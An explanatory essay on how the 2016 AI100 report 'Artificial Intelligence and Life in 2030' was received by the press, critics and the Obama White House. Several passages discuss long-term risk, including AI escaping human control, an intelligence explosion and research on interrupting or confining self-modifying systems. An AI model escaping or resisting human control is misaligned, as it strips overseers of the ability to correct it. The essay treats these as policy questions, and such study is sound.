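# How the 2016 AI100 report "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030" was received

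## What the report was asked to do and what it said about danger

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) forecasts how artificial intelligence would change daily life in a typical North American city by 2030. Seventeen experts wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that commissions such a report about every five years. Most of its 52 pages cover applications such as self-driving cars, medical records and tutoring software. Perhaps a dozen sentences address whether AI could endanger people on a large scale, and those are the sentences readers later disputed.

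AI100 grew out of a study that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research organised in 2008 and 2009, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He brought together AI researchers and some scholars of philosophy, law and cognitive science to discuss the field's future. One group considered near-term developments, another speculative long-term outcomes, and a third law and ethics. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. In *Reflections and Framing*, AI100's founding memo, Horvitz (2014) explained that no single study could easily cover everything the groups had raised, and set out a programme that would revisit these issues for a hundred years.

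Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed the project at Stanford in 2014. A Standing Committee runs it, recruits each Study Panel and sets the panel's task. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, chaired the committee at the time, and Eric Horvitz was one of its seven members. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first Study Panel. The other sixteen panel members included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Ryan Calo and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI.

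To follow the disputed passages, readers need four terms. Narrow AI handles particular tasks, such as reading X-rays or playing chess. General AI would do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Long-term risk is the possibility, whether near or distant, that much more capable future AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe.

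The panel contrasted AI "specialized" for particular tasks with "general purpose" AI. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, a retrospective on the report, Grosz and Stone (2018) described general purpose AI as a capability that engineers could put into any device to make it more intelligent, and wrote that it "remains science fiction". They wrote that people assume a self-driving car could also learn to fold laundry, because people do both, but that the two jobs need very different algorithms.

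### The charge and the timetable

The Standing Committee had expected to spend several years shaping the first study. Within months of the launch, according to Grosz and Stone, AI was entering daily life and attracting so much public scrutiny that the committee compressed the schedule. It wrote the charge in the summer of 2015, and the panel started work that autumn. Members brainstormed online, then drafted their sections in a full-day session at the AAAI conference in February 2016. They settled the main messages at another conference in July. (Grosz and Stone date that meeting to 2017, which must be a slip, since the report came out on 1 September 2016.) Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the hurry left the panel less varied in geography and academic field than they had wanted.

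The committee considered asking for a survey of AI's subfields, or a close study of one technology or one industry. It chose city life instead, because many AI technologies would meet there in the lives of the same people, and it narrowed the question to North America because the panel had no time to do justice to cities elsewhere. The charge asked for possible advances over fifteen years, their effects on daily urban life, the technical and legal work needed to bring them about, and the actions that would steer them toward the social good. The panel picked eight domains:

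- transportation
- home and service robots
- healthcare
- education
- low-resource communities
- public safety and security
- employment and the workplace
- entertainment

The report did not cover military uses because it focused on cities. The committee said in the preface that it did not mean to play down the importance of watching AI's effects on warfare.

Nobody asked the panel whether AI might one day threaten humanity, and a fifteen-year forecast about buses and hospitals could reasonably omit the question. The panel still answered it briefly in the most prominent part of the report. Grosz and Stone later explained that, in general, the authors deliberately gave little weight to positions they thought excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a "balanced and sober assessment" from people at the heart of the field.

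### What the panel said about timing

The disputed passages contain three claims that are easy to confuse: that danger from AI is not near, that superhuman machines are probably impossible, and that fear of AI is itself harmful. A person could accept any one and reject the other two.

Most of the passages on danger concern timing. On page 4, in the executive summary, AI100's panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel never defined "imminent", but a few lines later it named the years up to 2030 as the period under consideration, so the natural reading is that no threat to humankind would arrive by then. On that reading, the panel took no position on later years such as 2045, and it offered no probability for a catastrophe at any date. The word "found" suggests an inquiry, but the body of the report contains no inquiry into threats to humankind.

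The next sentence on page 4 comes closest to giving a reason. The panel wrote that no one had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that no one was likely to "in the near future", a forecast without a date. The panel seems to imply that a machine with no lasting aims of its own has no motive to turn on anyone. The sentence leaves open whether a machine needs such aims to do great harm, and whether people would deliberately build machines that have them.

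In a related passage on page 10, the panel thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", but added that people could use AI to do harm. This passage covers deliberate harm by machines or their users, but not harm that nobody intended. The panel did raise that possibility on page 46, in a discussion of civil liability, where it considered the prospect that AI will "behave in ways designers do not expect". There it was concerned with who should pay for the damage, since courts normally compensate only for injuries that someone could have foreseen.

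Two other passages bear less directly on timing. The panel also wrote on page 4 that each application "typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". It dropped the word "typically" when it repeated the point on page 7 and in the margin of page 5, where it was one of the report's highlighted messages. The passage describes how engineers worked in 2016, and if that remained true, general AI could hardly arrive soon. The panel gave no argument that it would remain true. It did expect, on page 17, that practitioners would run into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone (deep learning trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data) and would return to some older methods.

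The other passage, on page 42, opens the policy chapter. The panel predicted that advances would come "gradually", and not in "sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", which would make it easier for society to adapt. It added in the next sentence that small improvements in technique, computing power or data "can occasionally lead to novel, game-changing applications". The panel thus expected methods to improve steadily but occasionally produce abrupt results. This fits the transportation chapter, where the panel called the progress of self-driving cars between 2004 and 2012 "speedy and surprising" and warned that their arrival in daily life might be sudden enough to surprise the public.

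The report more firmly expected gradual change in jobs. It judged the sudden replacement of all human work within a generation "highly unlikely", but expected AI to enter almost every kind of employment over time. The page 42 passage leaves open how large a jump in ability could follow from a small change in method, and in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), some of the same people, including Stone, called for research into the basis of "sudden advances in AI capabilities".

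### "Probably even possible"

The report's boldest sentence, in the opening paragraph of the overview on page 6, says that, unlike in the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon ...". "On the horizon" is another statement about timing, but "probably even possible" applies to every future date, although the panel was asked to look only as far as 2030.

The panel offered no argument for them, and it is not obvious what they rule out. Taken literally, the sentence is about a race of robots, something like a rival species with bodies. A reader could agree that this is a film-maker's fantasy and still expect software to outperform people at nearly everything. The panel did think machines could beat humans at particular tasks, and it expected "super-human performance" before long in the sensing that driving requires.

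The panel's own definition of intelligence, six pages later, is also in some tension with this. It placed calculators, animal brains, thermostats and human brains on a single spectrum, and wrote that a calculator differs from a brain in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" and not in kind. It also wrote that the spectrum gives the human brain no special status. This definition doesn't imply a ceiling at the human level. One could still believe in a ceiling for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the engineering, but the panel would need to explain them.

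The paragraph begins by calling the frightening AI of films and novels "fictional", then moves straight on to safer driving and better schools. A reader of the overview with a serious worry about advanced AI would find that worry grouped with the movies. By contrast, AI100's third panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

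### Fear, regulation and the recommendations

The executive summary ends on page 5 with the claim about fear. If society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the panel warned, "missteps that slow AI's development or drive it underground will result", and these would hold back work on making AI safe and reliable. This is a prediction about people and institutions, and it could be true even if AI were very dangerous. By citing the harm to safety work, the panel assumed that such work matters.

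The wording is stronger than the support for it. The panel wrote that the missteps "will" result, but did not explain who would carry on the work underground, or how much worry counts as "primarily" fear. It also did not consider that some fear might prompt the safety research it wanted to protect. When the project began in 2014, Horvitz's memo had proposed that future panels study how anxiety about losing control of machines, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down valuable research. The 2016 panel presented this idea as a conclusion. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* quoted Grosz making a similar point, that openness about the design of AI systems would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion".

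The panel's view of regulation follows from the same concern. On page 48 it recorded a consensus that "attempts to regulate “AI” in general would be misguided", and gave two reasons: AI has no clear definition, and the risks differ greatly from one domain to another. The panel was objecting to a single body of law for everything called AI, not to regulation as such. It expected various industries to need their own "distinct, appropriate, regulations", wanted government to be able to write rules where necessary, and thought some existing regimes might need fundamental changes. It did not settle who would deal with dangers that belong to no particular industry, which might include those of general AI.

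The report's main evidence on how to regulate came from privacy law. A study of four European countries and the United States had found that strict, detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to focus on avoiding fines. Broader mandates in the United States and Germany, combined with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, did more to make companies take responsibility for privacy. Deirdre Mulligan, a co-author of that study, sat on AI100's Standing Committee. The comparison supports a preference for broad, enforced mandates over detailed rules, but it has little bearing on whether public fear produces bad rules or on how to govern a technology whose failures might be irreversible.

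The panel made three formal recommendations, on pages 43 and 44. Governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI, so that officials do not block promising applications out of ignorance or approve risky ones on a company's word. Lawmakers should remove real and perceived obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems, including ambiguities in computer-fraud and copyright law that may deter outsiders from examining proprietary software. Public and private funders should spend more on interdisciplinary studies of AI's effects on society.

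Safety does appear under the last of these, as one of the things researchers should learn to assess and improve. The nearby examples are a self-driving car that crashes and a medical device that fails.

### Long-term risk in the full text

The report does not use the words "superintelligence" or "singularity", or mention Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case for worrying about machines far more capable than people. Apart from brief dismissals on pages 4 and 6, the panel did not discuss long-term risk. The closest the report comes is a line in the preface, which the Standing Committee signed, noting that the Asilomar participants had considered "long-term possibilities".

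The fifteen-year horizon explains only part of this, because the panel looked further ahead when it discussed the economy. It wrote that in the long run a larger share of the workforce might lose well-paid "cognitive" jobs than had lost factory jobs, that most citizens might find their labour worth too little to live on, and that a guaranteed basic income might become necessary. It also suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" might one day support us. The panel thought the debate about sharing AI's wealth should start immediately, before that wealth existed, but it did not apply the same reasoning to controlling the systems that would produce it.

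In the founding memo, Horvitz listed eighteen sample topics for AI100's committees and panels, including "Loss of control of AI systems". This topic covered superintelligences that do not act as humans wish and the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about and what could make them less likely. He predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced. But he wanted those concerns studied even if they proved unwarranted, and thought a study could reduce them either by "showing the infeasibility of concerning outcomes" or by offering guidance on making those outcomes less likely. The 2016 panel said in half a sentence that such outcomes were probably infeasible, but did not show this and gave no guidance on loss of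 control.

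## How newspapers, broadcasters and commentators covered it

Stanford released the report on Thursday 1 September 2016, and the first stories ran the same day. Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, keeps a list of his press coverage on the UT Austin website. It includes 23 outlets that ran the story or a related one that September, among them the New York Times, the Irish Times, the Daily Mail and the Straits Times. He listed seven for the second AI100 report, in September 2021. His list is only a rough measure, since he had more reason to save coverage of the report he had chaired. But the first report clearly reached well beyond the technology press, and Grosz and Stone mention requests to translate it into several languages.

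### What each outlet led with

The Stanford News press release did not mention a threat to humankind. It opened with the forecast for city life, under a quotation about sharing "the fruits of an AI-dominated economy". The panel had used a milder phrase, "the economic fruits of AI technologies", which Horvitz (2016) quoted correctly that December in a slide presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The closest the release came to discussing danger was Grosz's line about unjustified fear and Stone's remark that most of what people knew about AI came from science fiction. Journalists who led with a robot uprising must have got the idea elsewhere, most likely from the executive summary.

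Several outlets printed the Stanford News release. Nanowerk's *Study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016) reproduced it on the first day. The electronics site I-Connect007 ran it on 7 September, and SpaceDaily ran it on 12 September under the byline "Staff Writers". Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, kept much of the release's opening in its own announcement and featured Grosz, one of its professors.

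The technology news site GeekWire added more to the press release. Its summary of the eight domains follows the release closely, and the sentence on cameras, drones and crime software is identical, but it also gives the main difficulties in each domain, such as the high cost of robots and the danger of dividing students into haves and have-nots. GeekWire also quoted the report directly and told readers that the White House was preparing its own report.

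Local interest shaped some of the coverage. The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016) began with Peter Stone, the professor in its headline. The Houston Chronicle, also in Texas, ran the headline "Report: Artificial intelligence to transform urban cities". The Christian Science Monitor published "AI in the real world: Tech leaders consider practical issues", by Joseph Dussault, on 4 September. (*Peter Stone (professor)*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the Chronicle and Monitor headlines.)

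Grosz and Stone list the New York Times among the papers that covered the report. Commentators discussed the report alongside a Times story by John Markoff about five companies (Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft) that were forming a group to work on AI ethics. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines*, Markoff inferred that the companies wanted to head off government regulation at least as much as to protect the world from bad machines. The magazine contrasted the companies' approach with that of AI100, which in its view left the ethical problem to government.

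The technology site SiliconANGLE drew on the same Times story and got the report wrong. Its article, *It's the end of the world as we know it* (2016), opened with lines from *The Terminator* and said that, according to the Stanford report, regulating AI "won't be possible". The panel had objected only to regulating AI "in general". The article also listed the military among the areas the report expected to change soon, although the report did not cover military uses.

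On radio, Stone spoke live on the BBC's Newsday and gave an interview to Spark, a programme on Canada's CBC. NPR's Science Friday ran a 17-minute segment titled "Making the Most of A.I.'s Potential", according to its *Peter Stone* page. The producers introduced the report by describing the good that "properly-channeled" AI could do by 2030 in transport, education and neighbourhoods. Stone appeared with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who thought the report too dismissive of long-term risk.

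MIT Technology Review published Will Knight's article "AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe" on 1 September, and gotcha! reposted the text as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Knight began by saying that AI was unlikely to enslave or eliminate humankind soon, then turned to its effects on work, schools and transport. He quoted one panel member, Oren Etzioni, and three scientists from outside the panel, two of whom had reservations about the report's treatment of risk. The third, Ron Arkin of Georgia Tech, welcomed the report. His university publicised the article in *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), which described Arkin as celebrating a report that dispelled the "doomsday prophecies" of popular culture and did not mention the other two scientists.

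### From "imminent threat" to "isn't dangerous"

The most striking headlines came from a sentence on page 4, in which AI100's panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel aimed the sentence at journalists, opening it with a contrast to "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press". The limit of 2030 comes two sentences later.

GeekWire's story loosened the time limit on the first day of coverage. The story's headline on Cosmic Log, *Study: AI will change our lives but won't kill us* (2016), gives no date, but the second paragraph tells readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years". Further down, GeekWire reported that the panel saw no cause for "immediate concern". This is a different claim, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2050 could agree that the threat isn't imminent and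 still think people should be concerned now because the precautions might take decades.

Knight kept the time limit in his first sentence, writing that catastrophe was unlikely "within the next decade or so". But he turned the finding into a claim about likelihood, which the panel had not made.

A second round of coverage came in November, when Fast Company wrote about the report and Digital Trends followed with *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. Digital Trends took the key sentence, on whether AI "poses an imminent threat to humanity", from Fast Company and not from the report. The panel had written "is" and "humankind", but the meaning was the same. The headline made larger changes. It replaced "imminent" with "next generation", which still suggests a time limit but could mean five years or thirty, and it left out the year 2030.

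In the coverage, "threat" also became "try to kill us". This would seem to me the more serious loss if the panel had been clearer about what it meant.

Although a system can endanger people without having any motive, Digital Trends had some basis for writing about motives because the panel itself had pointed to machines' lack of lasting goals.

Digital Trends was more careful in the body of its article than in the headline. It kept the word "imminent", told readers to relax about robot attacks "at least anytime soon", and quoted Stone's comment that people can use any technology "in evil ways". But it reported that the panel concluded with the reassurance, which is actually in the executive summary.

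Other sites then copied Digital Trends. Ripples Nigeria's *Next generation robots won't try to kill humans, study finds* reused its text almost unchanged. Jobs & Hire's *AI Robot Isn't Dangerous To Humankind, Stanford Study Confirms* (2016), published on 29 November, cites Digital Trends. The headline no longer included a time limit, and "confirms" suggests that somebody had run a test. The word "imminent" appeared only in the article's text, in a garbled sentence about robots that "do not possess imminent threat".

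A reader who saw only that last headline would think Stanford had shown that robots were permanently safe. The page 4 sentence does not support this, but the overview's remark about superhuman robots, which has no time frame, supports it a little. The press did not invent the emphasis on reassurance. In his December slides, Horvitz gave the page 4 finding its own slide, headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", though he quoted the sentence in full.

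### Trucks and flying vehicles by 2030

Knight also reported a prediction that automated trucks, flying vehicles and personal robots "will be commonplace by 2030". The panel had instead made two separate forecasts on page 7. One was that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace", in a passage mainly about cars. The other was that by 2030 the physical forms of AI in a typical city were "likely to include trucks, flying vehicles, and personal robots".

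Knight applied the first forecast's confident wording to the list in the second. The difference matters for scoring the report in 2030, because a few delivery drones and a small fleet of driverless trucks would satisfy "likely to include" but fall far short of "commonplace".

He then added that technical obstacles would limit "such technologies" to certain niches, which is hard to reconcile with their being commonplace. The panel's caution was narrower. It concerned the price and reliability of mechanical devices, and followed a passage on robots that deliver packages, clean offices and provide security.

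The mistake was easy to make, and Horvitz nearly made it himself. His slide on transportation reads "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace: cars, trucks, aircraft, drones". In 2018, Grosz and Stone instead weakened the panel's claim. They quoted the words "soon be commonplace" but replaced the panel's "will" with "may".

### How much space went to jobs, privacy and policing

The panel gave policing and employment a chapter of about two pages each and gave far less space to large-scale danger. The articles, to varying degrees, gave more space to large-scale danger than to those two topics.

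Eight of the fourteen paragraphs in Knight's article are about catastrophe or people's fear of it. Two are about jobs and include the panel's suggestion that displaced workers might need new social safety nets. Part of one sentence covers privacy, in relation to surveillance and data mining, and the article doesn't mention policing. GeekWire devotes about three paragraphs to danger and fear and one to the disruption of work. Its list of domains has an entry each for employment and public safety.

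Digital Trends had the most sensational headline of the three outlets, devoted three of its seven paragraphs to hostile robots, and mentioned the workplace only in a list of topics. But it gave policing a whole paragraph, more than either of the other two did, and quoted the panel's warning that police might overreach and violate people's privacy.

All three articles gave more space to danger than to jobs, even where the writer argued that the danger was remote. Three articles are a small sample, however.

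### Complaints about society and the poor

Some critics did not dispute what the panel said about catastrophe. The most detailed example is HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, an essay subtitled "Rethinking AI100". The essayist admired the panel's account of the technology and thought there was "perhaps no better source" on what AI had achieved and would soon achieve, but took the report's main message to be "don't be afraid!" and found it "on every page". The panel spent few sentences on the subject, so this is an exaggeration, but it shows that the reassurance dominated the report even for a reader with other interests.

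The essayist's first complaint was that the panel constantly invoked society without studying it. The Standing Committee had no social scientist, and the essayist suspected that "society" in the report really meant the officials, lawyers and judges who make decisions on its behalf. The Study Panel, however, did include scholars of law, political science and economics. It apparently had no sociologists or anthropologists, who study how families and communities live with technological change, and this seems to be the expertise the essayist found lacking.

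The essayist called it naive to suggest that automation would free people for creative pursuits, because most workers lack the education, money and connections to make a living that way. The essayist also asked whether workers who lose their jobs to machines should share in the wealth the machines create. That criticism is less fair, because the panel had asked for a public debate on that question, and both Stanford's release and Knight's article drew attention to it.

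In the sharpest passage, the essayist found it "kind of embarrassing" to suggest that the world's poorest people would benefit from AI by taking college classes on their iPads, since someone who lives on a dollar a day is unlikely to own one. This is a reasonable objection to hopes for online education, but it does not apply to the panel's main proposals for low-resource communities, which relied on public agencies rather than poor people's own devices. Horvitz's slides give three examples: finding children at risk of lead poisoning in Flint, Michigan, identifying pregnant women in Illinois at risk of adverse births, and reducing HIV among homeless people in Los Angeles.

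A related worry was that only those who can pay might have human teachers, while everyone else learns from machines. The panel had insisted that good education "will always require active engagement by human teachers". That addresses the fear that machines will replace teachers altogether, but not the worry about unequal access to them.

The essayist's larger complaint was that the panel had nothing to say about how a thinking machine upsets the modern idea of what a human being is. The essayist traced that idea to the seventeenth century, when philosophers set human beings apart from the rest of nature by their capacity to think. They regarded animals, plants and even the human body as machines, and held that machines cannot think. The essayist wrote that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had understood that a thinking machine would upset this idea, and enjoyed the provocation. The essayist wanted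 AI100 to become a joint project of AI researchers, anthropologists and philosophers.

The panel could fairly reply that it was asked to study city life over fifteen years. The objection is stronger against AI100 as a whole, because Horvitz's list of topics for the project included the philosophy of mind and the psychology of people and smart machines.

### Who sat on the panel, and what it left out

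Other readers complained that the panel was too narrow. Its membership list only partly supports the Daily Texan's description of the members as experts "from around the world" and the Standing Committee's statement in the preface that they represented diverse regions and specialties. Fourteen of the seventeen worked at American universities, companies or institutes. The other three were at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, Bar-Ilan University in Israel and the University of British Columbia in Canada.

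Grosz and Stone conceded the point in 2018 and reported that the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive process for later studies. The second panel covered a broader range of fields, and Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* lists psychology, sociology and public policy among them. The change addresses the HuffPost essayist's complaint about expertise better than the one about geography.

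The report's omission of warfare also left a gap on security, even though the committee acknowledged in the preface that military AI could be "destabilizing". Horvitz's slides show that the project's founders already knew of the subject. The Asilomar participants had flagged "criminal AI" and new openings for attack in 2009, and AI100's list of topics included both warfare and criminal uses. Grosz and Stone responded in 2018 that they expected future panels to take up military applications.

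## How governments used it: the Obama White House reports

The Obama administration was already working on AI policy when the AI100 report came out. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sponsored a series of workshops, and government reports followed. Officials drew on AI100 for those reports, but less than Grosz and Stone suggested when they later wrote that it "helped shape" both the workshops and the reports. The dates contradict their claim about the workshops.

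### What the White House did in 2016

OSTP announced its AI programme on 3 May 2016, four months before AI100 published its report. It promised public workshops and a new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person. In June OSTP also invited written comments from the public through a request for information, and received 161 responses.

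| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | OSTP announces the workshops and the subcommittee |
| 24 May | Workshop on law and governance, Seattle |
| 7 June | Workshop on AI for social good, Washington |
| 15 June | The subcommittee orders a federal research plan |
| 23 June | Workshop on emerging topics, Palo Alto |
| 28 June | Workshop on safety and control, Pittsburgh |
| 7 July | Workshop on social and economic effects, New York |
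| 22 July | The request for information closes |
| 1 September | AI100 publishes its report |
| 6 September | OSTP publishes the 161 responses |
| 12 October | The White House releases its main AI report and the research plan |
| 20 December | The White House releases a report on automation and the economy |

The main document of 12 October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), surveys the technology and its policy problems and makes 23 recommendations. Its companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), sets priorities for federally funded research. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which promotes computing research, noted that month that the plan got less press. The council had also recommended a separate study of jobs by the end of the year, so the Executive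 Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) a month before Obama left office.

### Whether AI100 influenced the workshops

The workshops ended eight weeks before the AI100 report appeared, so the published report could not have influenced them. But the panel had drafted its sections in February, and its members could have brought their ideas to the workshops.

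AI100 had several connections to these events. Horvitz, who designed the project, gave one of the two keynotes in Washington. The Computing Community Consortium co-sponsored that workshop, and its past chair, Greg Hager of Johns Hopkins University, sat on the Study Panel. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) lists the Washington workshop's themes as urban computing, the environment, health and public welfare, which overlap with AI100's interest in city life. Stanford, AI100's home, co-hosted the Palo Alto workshop. The University of Washington, where panel member Ryan Calo taught law, co-hosted the first one in Seattle. The NSTC's list of hosts names only institutions, so it does not show what Calo himself did.

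These connections show only that AI100's designer spoke at one workshop and that institutions close to the project helped run others, which is less than Grosz and Stone claimed. Ideas may also have travelled from the workshops to the panel, since it was still settling its main messages in July.

Grosz and Stone cite only one source for their claim, a White House blog post of 12 October by Ed Felten and Terah Lyons. Felten co-chaired the NSTC subcommittee and Lyons was its executive secretary. Lyons later joined the steering committee of the AI Index, an AI100 offshoot that publishes yearly data on AI.

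### What the White House documents cite AI100 for

Officials had time to use the AI100 report before October. They were still adding material in late September, including a federal policy on self-driving cars released on the 20th, and they consulted one web page for the research plan as late as 5 October.

*Preparing for the Future* cites AI100 in three footnotes, none of which supports a finding or a recommendation. Footnote 5 refers readers to the appendix of the AI100 report for a more detailed history of AI. Footnotes 48 and 49 are in a passage where the NSTC lists AI100 among several projects that had tried to predict the field's future. The others were the 2009 Asilomar study and a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with long-term risk.

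The Strategic Plan uses the AI100 report more. It cites the report for seven statements, all through a single footnote that gives no page number. One is that AI could improve wellbeing in nearly every part of society. Three concern education: AI-enhanced learning could be available to everyone, AI tutors could complement human teachers, and AI tools could help people keep learning throughout their lives. The other three concern machines that work alongside people, including the need for AI to get better at perceiving those people. All seven are general statements that many other sources could have supported.

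The Executive Office of the President did not mention AI100 in the December report's summary or in the account of how staff prepared the report. It credited the two October documents, the workshops and the public comments.

Officials also cited Study Panel members' work outside the AI100 report. The Strategic Plan has a boxed example on scheduling security patrols, based on a book by Milind Tambe, and cites an article on machine ethics that Oren Etzioni co-wrote. The December report cites an interview with Erik Brynjolfsson and a colleague. The White House would probably have drawn on the work of such prominent researchers even if AI100 had never existed, so it is hard to credit the AI100 report for ideas that also appear in the White House reports.

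The NSTC's recommendations only partly overlap with the panel's. The NSTC wanted agencies to have senior technical experts when they write rules for AI products, much as the panel wanted expertise at every level of government. The panel also called for removing legal obstacles for researchers who examine companies' AI systems, but none of the NSTC's 23 recommendations covers this.

The AI100 report may have contributed to a few paragraphs of the Strategic Plan, on education and on people working with machines. In *Preparing for the Future*, it served as background reading.

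### Regulation, jobs and weapons

The NSTC's position on regulation was close to the AI100 panel's, but it relied on public comments. The NSTC reported that most commenters thought broad regulation of AI research or practice "inadvisable at this time". That wording allows that such regulation could become advisable later, while the panel's reasons for opposing a general AI law would apply at any time.

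Unlike the panel, the NSTC also set out a procedure for regulators. It said they should ask which risks AI adds to a product and which it reduces, then check whether existing rules cover the added risks, and adapt the rules if they don't. If the new rules would raise costs or slow useful products, regulators should look for cheaper ways to get the same safety.

The main examples were cars and drones. A federal rule that took effect on 29 August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. Officials planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated. This is roughly how the panel's industry-by-industry regulation would work in practice, and it depends on an agency that already oversees the industry. Like the panel, the NSTC did not propose a regulator for general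 AI.

The panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. The NSTC also wrote that the main short-term economic effect would be the automation of tasks. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because economists had analysed automation task by task for years, and the December report draws on a well-known 2003 study that did so.

The White House was more worried about low-paid workers than the panel was. Its economists expected automation to affect lower-wage jobs most and widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. The panel had looked further ahead, to the loss of well-paid "cognitive" jobs.

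The Executive Office of the President also cited estimates that automation threatened 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, it noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. The economy can therefore absorb a lot of change overall, but individual workers may not recover. Ten or more years after losing their jobs in events such as plant closures, people still earn at least 10 percent less than they did before.

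The panel had raised the possibility of a guaranteed basic income in the long run. The summary of the December report proposes more conventional measures, such as job training, stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop in July that his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it.

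The NSTC also covered autonomous weapons, which AI100 had left out, and recommended that the government finish a single policy on them.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The two reports differ most on advanced AI. The NSTC saw "a broad chasm" between the narrow AI of 2016 and general AI. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

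This consensus was weaker than the NSTC made it sound. In a footnote to the same sentence, the NSTC reported that expert predictions ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, 24 years away. The Strategic Plan, released on the same day, says there was "no general consensus", although most researchers thought general AI was decades away. Officials also seem to have become slightly less confident over the autumn. The letter at the front of the October report calls general AI within 20 years "very unlikely", and the letter in the December report, which repeats much of the same text, calls it "unlikely".

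The NSTC then described the fear of an intelligence explosion after which, in the worst case, people would lose control of their future or die out. In a footnote, it said that such explosive growth was far from certain and might not be possible, and it offered a gradual alternative in which machine intelligence keeps improving slowly "even after surpassing human intelligence". The NSTC thus treated machines more intelligent than people as a serious possibility, whereas the AI100 panel had written that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible.

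The NSTC nevertheless concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified. Officials should work on the security, privacy and safety problems they could already see, which would build their capacity to handle worse ones, and fund research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. The NSTC thought some attention to harmful superintelligence was prudent, but that it should not be "the main driver" of policy.

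The NSTC's claim that the right policies are almost the same in both cases is weak, because it did not compare the policies each case would call for. Research on making AI reliable is useful either way. But if the fears are justified, a government might also want to slow some projects down or limit who can build the most capable systems, and those measures would have serious drawbacks and be hard to defend if the fears are wrong. The NSTC's view is easier to accept if general AI is decades away, because a government could add such measures later.

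That makes it important to notice when general AI is getting close. The NSTC recommended that its subcommittee track AI milestones and report on them to senior officials, and that companies tell the government when they expect to reach milestones soon. Researchers suggested watching for signs such as a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person, or a system that could apply what it learned on one task to many others. The NSTC warned that tracking would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

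The Strategic Plan says more about the research, including a short passage on AI that rewrites its own software. It calls for work on keeping such systems true to their designers' goals, confining them during testing, and enabling them to infer what their users value. The AI100 report has no comparable passage.

### Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was pleased

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on long-term risk, welcomed the October report, calling the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI quoted the NSTC's discussion of superintelligence at length, including the line about "little impact on current policy", without objecting.

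The NSTC agreed with the AI100 panel that general AI was not close and that governments should concentrate on nearer problems. People worried about long-term risk responded differently to the two reports mainly because of how each treated that worry. The panel, whose report they had criticised, mentioned the worry alongside the movies and warned that fear would do harm. The NSTC explained it fairly in a few paragraphs and recommended research on it. MIRI highlighted that recommendation at the top of its response.

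Research was also most of what people concerned about long-term risk had asked for. Andrew Critch of MIRI, in a response to OSTP's request for information, wanted AI researchers to learn the habit of searching for ways a system could fail, as computer security experts do, and to start on a theory of superintelligent machines before anyone runs one. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics:

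- keeping AI on course when human feedback is rare
- making sure that people can interrupt it
- stopping it from taking its objectives too literally
- enabling it to work out what people want

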